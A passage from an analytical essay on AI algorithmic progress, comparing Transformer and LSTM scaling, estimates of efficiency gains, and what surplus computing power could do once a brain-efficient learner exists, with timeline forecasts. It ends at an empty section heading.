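C is the training computation. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gains more from each additional FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives the computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

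C(LSTM) ∝ C(Transformer)^(0.093/0.067) = C(Transformer)^1.39

The LSTM's handicap therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation. The team estimated it at roughly 77-fold at 2017 scale and, for an early Transformer, at 352-fold at 2023 scale, assuming a typical notable model used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
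|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction (smaller models, more text) | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times below Ho's estimate, and the large factors are not robust. The biggest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extend the trend by roughly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho considers the extrapolation very bold, though he accepts that gains of this kind probably explain a good part of his estimate.

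Independent evidence supports a large step when the Transformer appeared. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the Transformer needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 system to reach the same translation quality. The size of the Transformer's advantage in 2023 is very uncertain, but it was probably much larger than that of any other single change to the learning algorithm in those years.

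By the same kind of count, a brain-efficient learner would need 300 to 3,000 times less training computation than a leading LLM. The extrapolated Transformer step is at the low end of that range, so there may be one precedent for a step that large in computation. There is no precedent for a step of the required size in data. The Transformer made it practical to learn from far more text, but it did not reduce the amount language models need to anywhere near a child's 200 million words.

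### Why gains that grow with scale cut both ways

If an algorithm's advantage grows with computation, discovering it later brings a bigger jump. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of an invention that would save a factor of 3 today but a factor of 100 if someone found it after further scaling. It also describes a hypothetical compute overhang in which nobody invented the Transformer until 2026, when a badly made first version might beat LSTMs by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

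Such an idea can also go unnoticed. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. Suppose a new algorithm has an exponent of 0.12, but at 10^17 FLOP, a few minutes on one H100, a Transformer can match it with a hundredth of the computation. A researcher with only a few chips would reasonably abandon it. But by the same arithmetic as before, its efficiency relative to the Transformer improves about twofold with every tenfold increase in computation, so it would match the Transformer at roughly 10^24 FLOP and be about eight times better at 10^27.

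But large clusters also make such algorithms easier to find. The bigger an algorithm's advantage, the less it matters that its first version is clumsy and that engineers have spent years tuning the old method. Forethought thinks it would probably have been impossible to keep the Transformer undiscovered for long as computation grew. If that is typical, researchers tend to find these algorithms soon after clusters become big enough for them to show an advantage, which leaves little time for a surplus to build up.

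The Transformer's history fits this pattern. Its advantage over LSTMs was some tens of times when it arrived, and grew as companies built larger clusters. Progress looked steady for several years, although a good part of it came from one idea. A yearly rate of progress can therefore mislead. Modern Transformers trained on ever more computation improve by about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, and not at all if it is an ordinary Transformer trained with the same amount of computation.

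An algorithm that overtakes others only above 10^24 FLOP would also differ from the kind of discovery Byrnes expects. He thinks a brain-like learner could train on about ten H100s, so its advantage should be visible in small experiments. Only the few companies that can afford runs above 10^24 FLOP would have the other kind of algorithm, and they would have watched it improve from one large run to the next.

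### What the smaller gains consist of

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten in all, or about 30% a year. He puts other progress in separate categories, including better data, the ability to handle longer texts, and engineering that keeps chips busy. Gains from keeping chips busy are limited, since a chip cannot be more than fully used.

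As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, some 600 times more. He suggests that the saving could break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600.

He chose the factors to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training LLMs.

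Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. He described companies regularly finding savings of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and see the share of their peak speed that it achieves drop from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although they only recovered speed that the new chips should have provided. This explanation is plausible, but Byrnes is guessing how Amodei reached his estimate.

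A commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only about six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, alone gave about a factor of two. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the years to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10 in response to the criticism. The yearly rate would have to be several times higher to change his conclusion.

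*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, gives a similar figure for models. Patel and a co-author took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text saved a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The combined saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Patel and the co-author caution that much of the work on recipes made very large runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot detect.

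The 12-fold gain came from choosing better text out of more than any person could read, so it would do little for a learner that needed only a lifetime's experience. The history of LLMs since 2018 is therefore weak evidence that learning itself has become much more efficient. Patel also doubts, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), that recent years have brought much progress in the sample efficiency of training.

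Byrnes cares about this history because it bears on an older dispute. One school of thought, which he loosely associates with Christiano, holds that people quickly get close to the best performance their data and hardware allow. In 2018 Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the data, hardware and non-AI software of 2017, could plausibly come near the state of the art in three years. The other school expects thousands of person-years of work to uncover improvements worth orders of magnitude. Byrnes sides with the first school, except on new paradigms, and thinks the LLM record favours it. Christiano is the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, but this view supports a sharp one. If refinement adds little, the first brain-like learner that works well will already be close to its best, and there will be no long period in which it is useful but inefficient.

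The same record causes trouble for Byrnes if the first version turns out to be wasteful anyway. At 30% a year, closing Greenblatt's thousandfold gap would take

log(1,000) / log(1.3) ≈ 26 years.

In that case the surplus computation could not be put to use until someone had another large idea. LLM history is therefore evidence against a steady climb from 1,000 lifetimes to one within a few years, but it doesn't show whether the first version would start near one lifetime or stay near 1,000. That depends on whether that version contains the brain's main trick or only part of it. Byrnes himself says the LLM comparison is far from strong evidence, and adds that a brain-like learner would allow much faster experiments because each run would need little computation.

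### The sixtyfold estimate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), estimates a much higher rate. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, using Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the median gives 16-fold. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

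A critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had reportedly used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weak algorithms, so any competent successor would look like a breakthrough. When the author removed these models, the average annual fall shrank to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong. The critic still distrusted the method, with reason, since the lines for individual capability levels imply anything from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall each year. But the critic's own forecast for one level was a 13-fold fall over the next year, so the two roughly agreed on the direction and size of the effect.

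Matching an existing model is easier than making the advance that produced it. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher, in a method known as distillation. Ho's post cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher, which has to exist first.

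Applying the 60-fold rate to a brain-like learner without allowing for distillation would be a mistake. Distillation could reduce the computation needed for each new copy of the learner's knowledge, which would help a company sell skills the learner already had, but it would not necessarily make the learner better at acquiring new ones. The slower rates are a better guide to how much computation the learner would need to learn a new profession from a person's amount of experience.

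### Where efficiency curves begin

Measured progress also looks smooth because measurement usually starts after the breakthrough. Hernandez and Brown, for example, started with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and tracked the computation needed to match it. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less. The reduction came in five steps, the largest of which was 4.3-fold.

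The factor of 44 is measured from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over the systems before it. No earlier system had matched its performance, and it would have been hard to work out how much computation an older method would have needed to do so. Hernandez and Brown argue that these unmeasured gains are probably larger than the measured ones. For example, they guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, an earlier DeepMind game-playing program, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

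By this argument, a record of smooth improvement would exist even if each new ability began with a jump, so the record is weaker evidence for gradual progress. The argument isn't evidence that the jumps were sudden. The hidden gain from older image-recognition methods to AlexNet could have built up over many years of work on neural networks, and the 1,000-fold figure is a guess.

Hernandez and Brown cite Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, which provides partial evidence from areas with a longer history. Better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware did, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over years. Grace thought her figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems that are going well.

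Both sides can be right about chess, because the surplus of hardware that hippke measured was real but programmers took years to use it up. AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear case. That is only modest evidence against one in machine learning, because a data centre can load a better program the same day, while most technologies can't make use of old equipment so easily. An airline that learns of a better wing, for example, has to wait for new aircraft.

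### Attempts to learn from little data

Few researchers worked on data efficiency while text was plentiful, so contests that limit the data help show how much researchers had overlooked. The BabyLM Challenge asks entrants to train the best language model they can on a small, fixed amount of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 30 entries and recommends ways of training on little data.

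The NanoGPT Slowrun gives a clearer measure of progress. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited computation and time, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. qlabs.sh, which runs the contest, reported a tenfold improvement in data efficiency in only a few weeks.

Rapid early gains like these are common when people start optimising for something new. Kim and colleagues combined methods known for decades. With 200 million tokens, strong weight decay alone would bring the loss down to an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Averaging many models instead lowered this estimate to 3.34, and training each model to suit the group lowered it to 3.27. These steps are modest and anyone could have taken them earlier, but there was little reason to until computation became cheap.

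In the older NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use fixed hardware and unlimited text to reach a target loss as quickly as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a series of changes, some of which saved about a second each. Two years of open competition produced many small improvements but no successor to the Transformer.

The data-limited results are newer and could still support either large steps or small ones. So far, the largest measured reductions in training data are about tenfold for ordinary text and 17.5-fold for Kim and colleagues' mathematical text. Nobody has tested the tenfold reduction on an LLM trained on 10 trillion tokens. Even if it held, the LLM would still need 5,000 times as many tokens as a person, down from 50,000 times.

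### What a large step would look like beforehand

The early sign of a new algorithm like the Transformer would be the slope of its results. When trained at several sizes, it would gain more from each increase in computation than the Transformer does, even if it was still worse at every size tested. Checking this takes little computation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. A laboratory that routinely compared slopes would be less likely to discard a good algorithm or be surprised by a rival's.

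A learner with human sample efficiency should appear first where data is scarce and computation is unlimited. Under the Slowrun's rules, an algorithm that ran a thousand times too slowly for practical use but learned far more from each sentence would win easily. It could still be commercially useless for years, as Byrnes expects, because nobody would pay for its computation. A warning sign would be an entry that needed a hundredth of the usual text when others needed a tenth, and whose advantage grew as the text allowance changed. How soon it became commercially useful would then depend on how quickly the computation it needed fell.

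The strongest evidence against a large step would be a series of intermediate ones. If researchers added one technique after another, raising the saving in data from 10-fold to 100-fold and then to 1,000-fold, and companies adopted each technique for their own models, then reaching human efficiency later would add little to what existing clusters could already do. A brain-inspired learner that made money while still needing hundreds of human lifetimes' worth of computation would also be evidence against a large step.

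Several more years without much progress would fit both views. Christiano's side could take them as a sign that the problem is hard and the gains will be slow, and Byrnes expects his algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds. A few large gains in the data-limited contests would be more informative, especially if the amount of computation used for each were published.

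## What surplus computation would buy once a brain-efficient learner existed

Suppose the large step happened and a company had a learner that reached adult competence using about 10^24 FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform about 3,000 times that much computation in 90 days. The owner could train a larger model on more experience, finish a training run sooner, run many copies of the trained system, or test thousands of changes to the algorithm. These uses compete for the same chips, and each has diminishing returns for different reasons.

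### A larger model with more experience

Training computation grows with both network size and the amount of experience, so a company with 3,000 lifetimes of computation could give one brain-sized network 3,000 lifetimes of experience, give a network 3,000 times the size of a brain a single lifetime, or increase both about 55 times (55 × 55 ≈ 3,000). There would be enough text for 55 lifetimes, because a person takes in 200 million words by adulthood. Fifty-five times that is 11 billion words, and a large LLM trains on about a thousand times more.

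Nobody knows which split would work best. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reports an argument by Shulman that people stop learning far too early for the size of their brains. If something like the Chinchilla scaling law held for people, the best amount of learning for a brain would be millions of years. Evolution could not provide that, because early humans died of other causes long before. A brain-sized network on a machine could learn for that long and might become much more capable as a result. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains much. People's skills tend to level off with practice, he suspects the brain's memory is much too small for the argument to hold, and the cortex probably follows a different scaling law from LLMs.

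Shulman does not expect the payoff from more learning to be proportional. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he says that wages double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He thinks a million years of education might plausibly make someone 4 to 16 times as productive as a typical person with a graduate degree, but certainly not 10,000 times.

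### The evidence from Go

AlphaGo Zero is the best-documented case of a learner passing through the whole human range. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. The program started with random moves and played against itself. At each position, its network guided a search through possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. The program played 4.9 million games in about three days.

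Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games. Top human professionals are at about 3,600 to 3,800, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). Greenblatt measured a climb from about 2,400 at hour 15 of the three-day run to 4,000 at hour 40. The run ended at around 4,500, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days and 29 million games, and it reached 5,185. This took about 12 times as much computation, if doubling the layers doubles the computation per game.

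| Stretch of training | Elo rating | Increase in computation | Elo gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 15 to 40 of the three-day run | 2,400 to 4,000 | 2.7× | 3,800 |
| Hours 40 to 72 of the same run | 4,000 to 4,500 | 1.8× | 2,000 |
| From the three-day run to the 40-day run | 4,500 to 5,185 | 12× | 640 |

By this estimate, the returns fell about sixfold as the program moved beyond the best humans. The last row probably still overstates the gain, because the team gave the program 5 seconds per move when rating the 40-day version but only 0.4 seconds for the three-day curve.

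In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives other reasons to distrust the first row. Developers lower the learning rate during a run, which can make progress within the run look faster than it would across separate runs of different sizes. The network was also the wrong size for some stages, and the larger network seems to have needed more computation to reach both 2,400 and 4,000. His estimate of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase allows for these problems. He places a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. At his rates, closing that gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take 24 to 560 times as much computation, a range he narrows to 30 to 300.

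In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes draws a different lesson from AlphaZero, the version of the program that also learned chess and shogi. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little more. Published results support this claim. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program started with only the rules and beat the best existing chess software within hours of training, and that the same algorithm, unmodified, did as well at shogi. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network to copy expert human moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught program beat it within a day.

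The two readings are compatible because Byrnes is counting research and Greenblatt is counting computation. Nobody had to improve AlphaGo Zero's algorithm between hours 15 and 40, but it had to keep training. Whether 30 to 300 times more computation would delay anyone depends on how much the learner needed to reach human level. If it needed one lifetime, the extra training would take between 1% and 10% of what Colossus 2 can do in 90 days, and Greenblatt's figures would allow a jump nearly as abrupt as the one Byrnes expects. If it needed 1,000 lifetimes, the extra training would take 10 to 100 times what the cluster can do in that time, and the owner would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

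### Why other skills may improve more slowly

Greenblatt's lower rate outside games, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, rests mainly on tests that people also take. He estimates that GPT-4 had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times more training computation than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT college entrance test, 1.2 on the law-school entrance test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about 1 standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, with perhaps ten times more computation per step. He says the error bars on all of this are huge.

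Few other skills benefit as much from searching ahead as Go does. Most of AlphaGo Zero's final strength came from search during play. Without it, the network rated 3,055 after 40 days of training, well below top professionals. Search works so well in Go because the program knows the rules exactly and can play out any line of moves without error. A brain-like learner could also think before acting, but it would have to predict other people, markets and materials, and its mistakes would grow with every step. Greenblatt suspects that without search, the returns in Go would be closer to 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in computation.

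Board games also take less brainpower than they seem to. Byrnes quotes Christiano as saying that a brain far smaller than an insect's could play chess much better than any human. Byrnes did a rough check and found this plausible, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he is unsure how much better.

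Brain size gives a more optimistic estimate. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or about 12% larger by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase is about 20 increases of 12%, so it would add about 6 standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt lowers this to between 3 and 5 under various assumptions about how synapses and training computation grow with brain volume. He gives the result little weight because he is mostly trying to predict systems like today's. It deserves more weight for a learner built on the brain's algorithm, though the extrapolation goes far beyond any human brain. Part of the correlation may also have other causes, such as ageing, which both shrinks brains and lowers scores.

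The choice of rate matters a great deal. The surplus of 3,000 lifetimes is about three and a half orders of magnitude. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, a system that began at the median of a profession with two million members would end up behind only a few dozen of them. At 4, it would end up 14 standard deviations above the median, and Greenblatt thinks human variation probably extends only to 7 to 9. If the system already matched top experts, even the lower rate would take it to the edge of the human range or beyond. The practical benefits of such scores are also unclear. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers get much more out of their computing power than ordinary ones do, so he sees no reason to expect the benefits to stop at the top of the human range, but they could shrink quickly a little way above it.

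### A faster training run

A growing child learns things in order. What a ten-year-old gets out of a book depends on having learned to read at six, so nobody could produce an adult by giving 20 copies of a newborn one year each. To fit 20 years into two weeks, the training time Byrnes expects, a learner would have to go

20 × 52.2 / 2 ≈ 520 times faster than a person.

(The 800-fold figure for the same two weeks assumed Cotra's 32-year lifetime.) At the central estimate of the brain's speed, a learner running 520 times faster needs 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which about 600 of Colossus 2's 440,000 chips could supply. The difficulty is using that many chips on experience that has to come in order.

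A developer can speed up the run in two ways. One is to make a single learner take in each moment faster. The other is to have many copies learn different things at the same time and merge what they have learned. Together they give

speed-up = k / (s + (1 − s) / n),

where k is how much faster than a person each copy goes through its experience, n is the number of copies, and s is the share of the lifetime that must happen in strict order. With a very large number of copies, this approaches k / s. If each copy can go 100 times faster than a person, a 520-fold speed-up is possible only if s is below 19%, or just under 4 of the 20 years. If each copy can go only 10 times faster, the strictly ordered part must be less than 5 months.

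Nobody knows how large that part is for people. Some of childhood is clearly dispensable, such as the third of it that people spend asleep. Much of the rest is practice, and a machine could probably do some of that in parallel.

AlphaGo Zero shows how far merging the learning of many copies can go in a suitable subject. Its three days of training contained about 8 years of thinking time, a roughly 1,000-fold speed-up according to the slides *AlphaZero Results*. Many copies of the network played separate games simultaneously, and each of the 700,000 parameter updates combined learning from 2,048 positions. The updates still ran one after another, because the program needed to be a decent player before its games contained anything useful to an expert. After 3 hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones, and by 19 hours it understood influence and territory. A game takes a minute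 or two at 0.4 seconds a move, so the program learned the result of its decisions almost at once.

Copies of any neural network can be merged in the same way. The copies start with identical parameters, have different experiences, and compute how each experience should change the parameters. The developer averages the changes and gives the result to every copy. If the developer does this often, the copies behave like one learner that takes in many streams of experience at once. If they train separately for long, they may store the same idea in different places, and averaging them can then produce a network worse than any single copy.

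If a thousand copies of the learner each studied a different subject, merging them might produce a system that knew all thousand, which no person could manage in a lifetime. Merging could not replace study in which each lesson depends on the one before. Copies that learn the same lesson at the same moment also waste computation. Developers of Go programs have met a similar inefficiency. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) compares a program trained over several years with one trained in two weeks, and counts the slower schedule as an advantage because it reduces delays and the overhead of working in parallel. Compressing a lifetime of learning into two weeks would probably take more than one lifetime of computation, but a company with enough computation for thousands of lifetimes could supply the extra.

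### Many copies of the trained system

At 35% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 performs about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The table divides this by the speed of one copy to get the number of copies, then converts copies into full-time workers, assuming a person works 2,000 hours a year and a copy works all 8,760. The last column divides up the $5.4 million it would cost to rent the cluster for an hour.

| FLOP/s per copy | Copies on Colossus 2 | Equivalent full-time workers | Rent per copy per hour |
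|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 3.9 million | 17 million | $1.40 |
| 10^15 (central) | 390,000 | 1.7 million | $14 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high) | 3,900 | 17,000 | $1,400 |

The world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which could run about 5 million copies of the learner at the central estimate and 50 million at Byrnes's. Shulman points out that millions of people in the United States earn over $100 an hour, so a copy that did such work around the clock all year would earn close to $1 million. At $14 an hour, it would cost about $120,000 to run. That difference would quickly attract buyers of computing time, and rents would rise and narrow the gap.

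Running more copies of the learner has an advantage over scaling it up, because it does not require building a mind better than a human one. Shulman argues from population growth. When a country's population doubles, its output eventually at least doubles, provided that it also builds the extra factories and equipment. Computers have not had this effect, because they have done only some of the economy's tasks. Each doubling of the world's computation has brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace human workers generally.

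LLM companies also run many copies of a model, and the cost of training it can pay off over billions of sessions, as Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Unlike those copies, copies of a brain-efficient learner could learn on the job. Each could learn a different trade in the time a person would need, and the owner could then try to combine what they had learned. In one day, 390,000 copies would together gain more than 1,000 years of working experience.

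The extra workers would be less useful for a single problem that requires step-by-step reasoning. For such a problem, the owner could run fewer copies at higher speed, for example 39,000 at ten times human speed, if the chips could exchange data quickly enough. The owner would also have to choose between more copies and larger networks. A network 55 times the size of the brain would need about 55 times as much computation, so the same cluster could run only about 7,000 copies. Identical copies would also share blind spots, so a thousand of them reviewing a design might all miss the same flaw.

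### Many training experiments at once

The owner could also use the surplus to run 3,000 versions of the learner, with researchers changing one thing in each and keeping whatever worked. Today's LLM developers cannot do this because a single full-sized run occupies much of their hardware for weeks or months.

Progress in Go suggests how much such work might achieve. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. That was in 2020, about three years after AlphaGo Zero, which works out to about 3.4-fold a year. The improvement came after the first success, as Christiano and Greenblatt would expect. But although Go experiments took less computation than LLM experiments, they still took enough that few people had the chips to run many of them.

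The number of rounds matters as well as the number of runs, because researchers use the results of one round to choose the next experiments. If a run takes two weeks, 90 days allow about six rounds of nearly 500 runs each. If learners can run at only 100 times human speed, a 20-year childhood takes 73 days, which leaves time for just one round of up to 3,000 runs. Researchers would then have to choose all the changes to test in advance, and most of those runs would be wasted.

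They could partly avoid this problem by stopping runs early. A learner that stops at the equivalent of age two needs a tenth of the time and computation of a complete run. These short runs would be enough to reject changes that damage basic perception or language, but not to discover which changes produce a better adult scientist.

### Limits that more arithmetic would not remove

Extra computation cannot speed up physical experience. A company that wanted 20 years of it in two weeks could run about 520 robots at once, but none of them could follow anything that takes longer than two weeks, such as a crop's growing season or a long illness. Simulators can run faster than real time, but only for the parts of the world that people already understand well enough to program. This limit matters less to a brain-efficient learner than to current AI because such a learner would need less experience,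 just as a person needs only hours to learn to operate a new robot arm. It also matters little for subjects that can be studied entirely on a computer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines a system that has never heard of cryptocurrency spending a day reading about it and experimenting with the code. If the system ran fast enough, that day would be worth months or years of human study.

Fields such as biology sit in between. A commenter on his post argues that brilliant mathematicians can outpace everyone else just by thinking, while some biological questions need real experiments however intelligent the researcher is. On other questions, even unlimited thought would make little progress. Shulman's example is weather, which is so chaotic that even an economy a trillion times larger might add only a week or so to short-term forecasts.

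A learner also needs feedback. Another commenter on Byrnes's post notes that game-playing programs had unlimited access to a perfect measure of success and could fail without consequences. Most work offers neither advantage. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that LLMs learning long tasks by trial and error gained less than one bit of information, equivalent to a single yes or no, for every 10,000 tokens they produced. AlphaGo Zero's search recommended a move at every turn, so the program did not have to wait for the final result.

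Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how much designed training a brain-efficient learner would need. Byrnes says that people who think in terms of LLMs would prepare an AI to run a restaurant by collecting files from successful owners or building a simulated restaurant, and that no human owner has ever learned that way. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with general human ability probably wouldn't need this for a restaurant. For harder tasks, he thinks even people would do better with purpose-built exercises, and an AI would have more reason to make them because all its copies can use what one copy learns. Even if Byrnes is right, a restaurant owner has to serve a menu for weeks to find out whether it works, and more computation wouldn't shorten that time.

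Memory could limit the number of copies long before computing speed did. At one byte per synapse, a copy fills about 350 chips, so Colossus 2 could hold only about 1,250 separate copies, instead of the 390,000 that its speed would allow under the central estimate of the brain's speed. Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes per copy would make room for roughly a million, which is more than that 390,000 but only about a quarter of the 3.9 million allowed by his own estimate of the brain's speed. Copies that did not learn on the job would need less memory because they could share one set of parameters, as users of an LLM do now. Copies that each learned a different trade would each need at least enough memory to store their own changes to those parameters.

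A company could test thousands of ideas on brain-sized learners, but training one learner 55 times larger on 55 times more experience would take all of Colossus 2 for 90 days, at a cost of nearly $12 billion in lost rent. Small runs would give some guidance, and useful ideas do not always need large clusters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that found more efficient algorithms while short of hardware. But small experiments predict large LLM runs imperfectly, and a new kind of learner would have no earlier large runs to check the predictions against. A careful owner would probably increase the size about tenfold at a time, which would spread the gains from scale over several training runs.

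## When it might happen, and whether other AI would get there first

Most forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate trends. Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train it, so her dates depended on falling chip prices and growing budgets. The arrival of a learner as sample-efficient as a human would not depend on these trends, because the hardware already exists and only the algorithm is missing. Someone could find the algorithm next year or in thirty years, so this scenario adds some probability of advanced AI to every year, including the earliest.

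How much it adds depends on what else a forecaster expects. If the discovery is independent of progress in LLMs, then

P(human-level AI by some date) = 1 − (1 − P(current methods get there)) × (1 − P(new algorithm)).

Suppose the chance of finding the algorithm within ten years is 25%. A forecaster who gave current methods a 50% chance of reaching human level in that time would raise that estimate to 62.5%. A forecaster who gave them a 10% chance would more than triple the estimate, to 32.5%. The scenario matters most to people who think there is plenty of time because they doubt that LLMs will reach human level.

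Trends in current systems would also give little warning. Test scores measure the progress of LLMs, so they could look the same whether the discovery was a month or ten years away. A slowdown in LLM progress would not be reassuring either, since it might lead researchers to try other approaches.

### Cheap experiments at the scale of a lifetime

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 argument for a sudden takeoff gave a reason to expect the discovery fairly soon. Training runs that use about as much computation as a human lifetime have only recently become cheap. The commenter put a lifetime at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which then cost roughly $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At Cotra's 2019 price, it would have cost $3 million. Many groups can therefore experiment at this scale for the first time, and a few can go far beyond it. If Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is right,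 the discovery will probably come within the next ten years.

The commenter did not think these reasons alone justified a probability above about 25% within ten years, which is a little under 3% a year at a constant rate. Including LLMs raised the total, partly because a new method could build on them.

Prices have not fallen as the commenter expected. At late-2026 rental prices, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $1.2 million, which a start-up can afford but most university groups cannot. The argument also depends on the discovery needing experiments of this size. Byrnes thinks it depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly, and toy models have been affordable for a long time. Cheaper computation helps most if the right algorithm looks unpromising until someone trains it at scale.

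Byrnes's own estimate is "probably 5 to 25 years", which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050.

### Decades of searching

Another commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years if LLMs fall short. Neuroscience is an old field, and it has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. The commenter argued that people expect human-level AI soon because LLMs succeeded, so if LLMs stall, we should feel relieved and not assume we are one insight away. Byrnes concedes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem.

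If people have searched for something without success for N years, and we know nothing else about how hard it is to find, a crude rule puts the chance of success in the next T years at T / (N + T). Counting seventy years of research on learning machines gives 10/80, or about 13%, for the next decade. But few people had the computing power to test an algorithm at the scale of the brain before about 2019, and counting only the seven years since then gives 10/17, or 59%. Both figures are probably too high, because the rule assumes that the algorithm exists and that people can find it. They are mainly useful for showing that the argument from decades of failure depends on whether researchers had a real chance of success in the early decades.

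Recent machine learning offers a better test. One commenter noted that several newer designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the Transformer but do not substantially beat it, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might belong to the whole approach, in which case variations on it reveal little about a different one. People learn from far less data than LLMs, which supports the reply because it shows that a different kind of learner can do much better.

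LLMs may also have slowed the search. A commenter cited François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI tests, as saying that OpenAI set the field back five to ten years by ending open publication and drawing attention away from other research. If so, a determined search could find more than recent years suggest. A 10% to 25% chance that people make the discovery within ten years, without much help from AI, seems defensible.

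### Learners that waste data but pay for themselves

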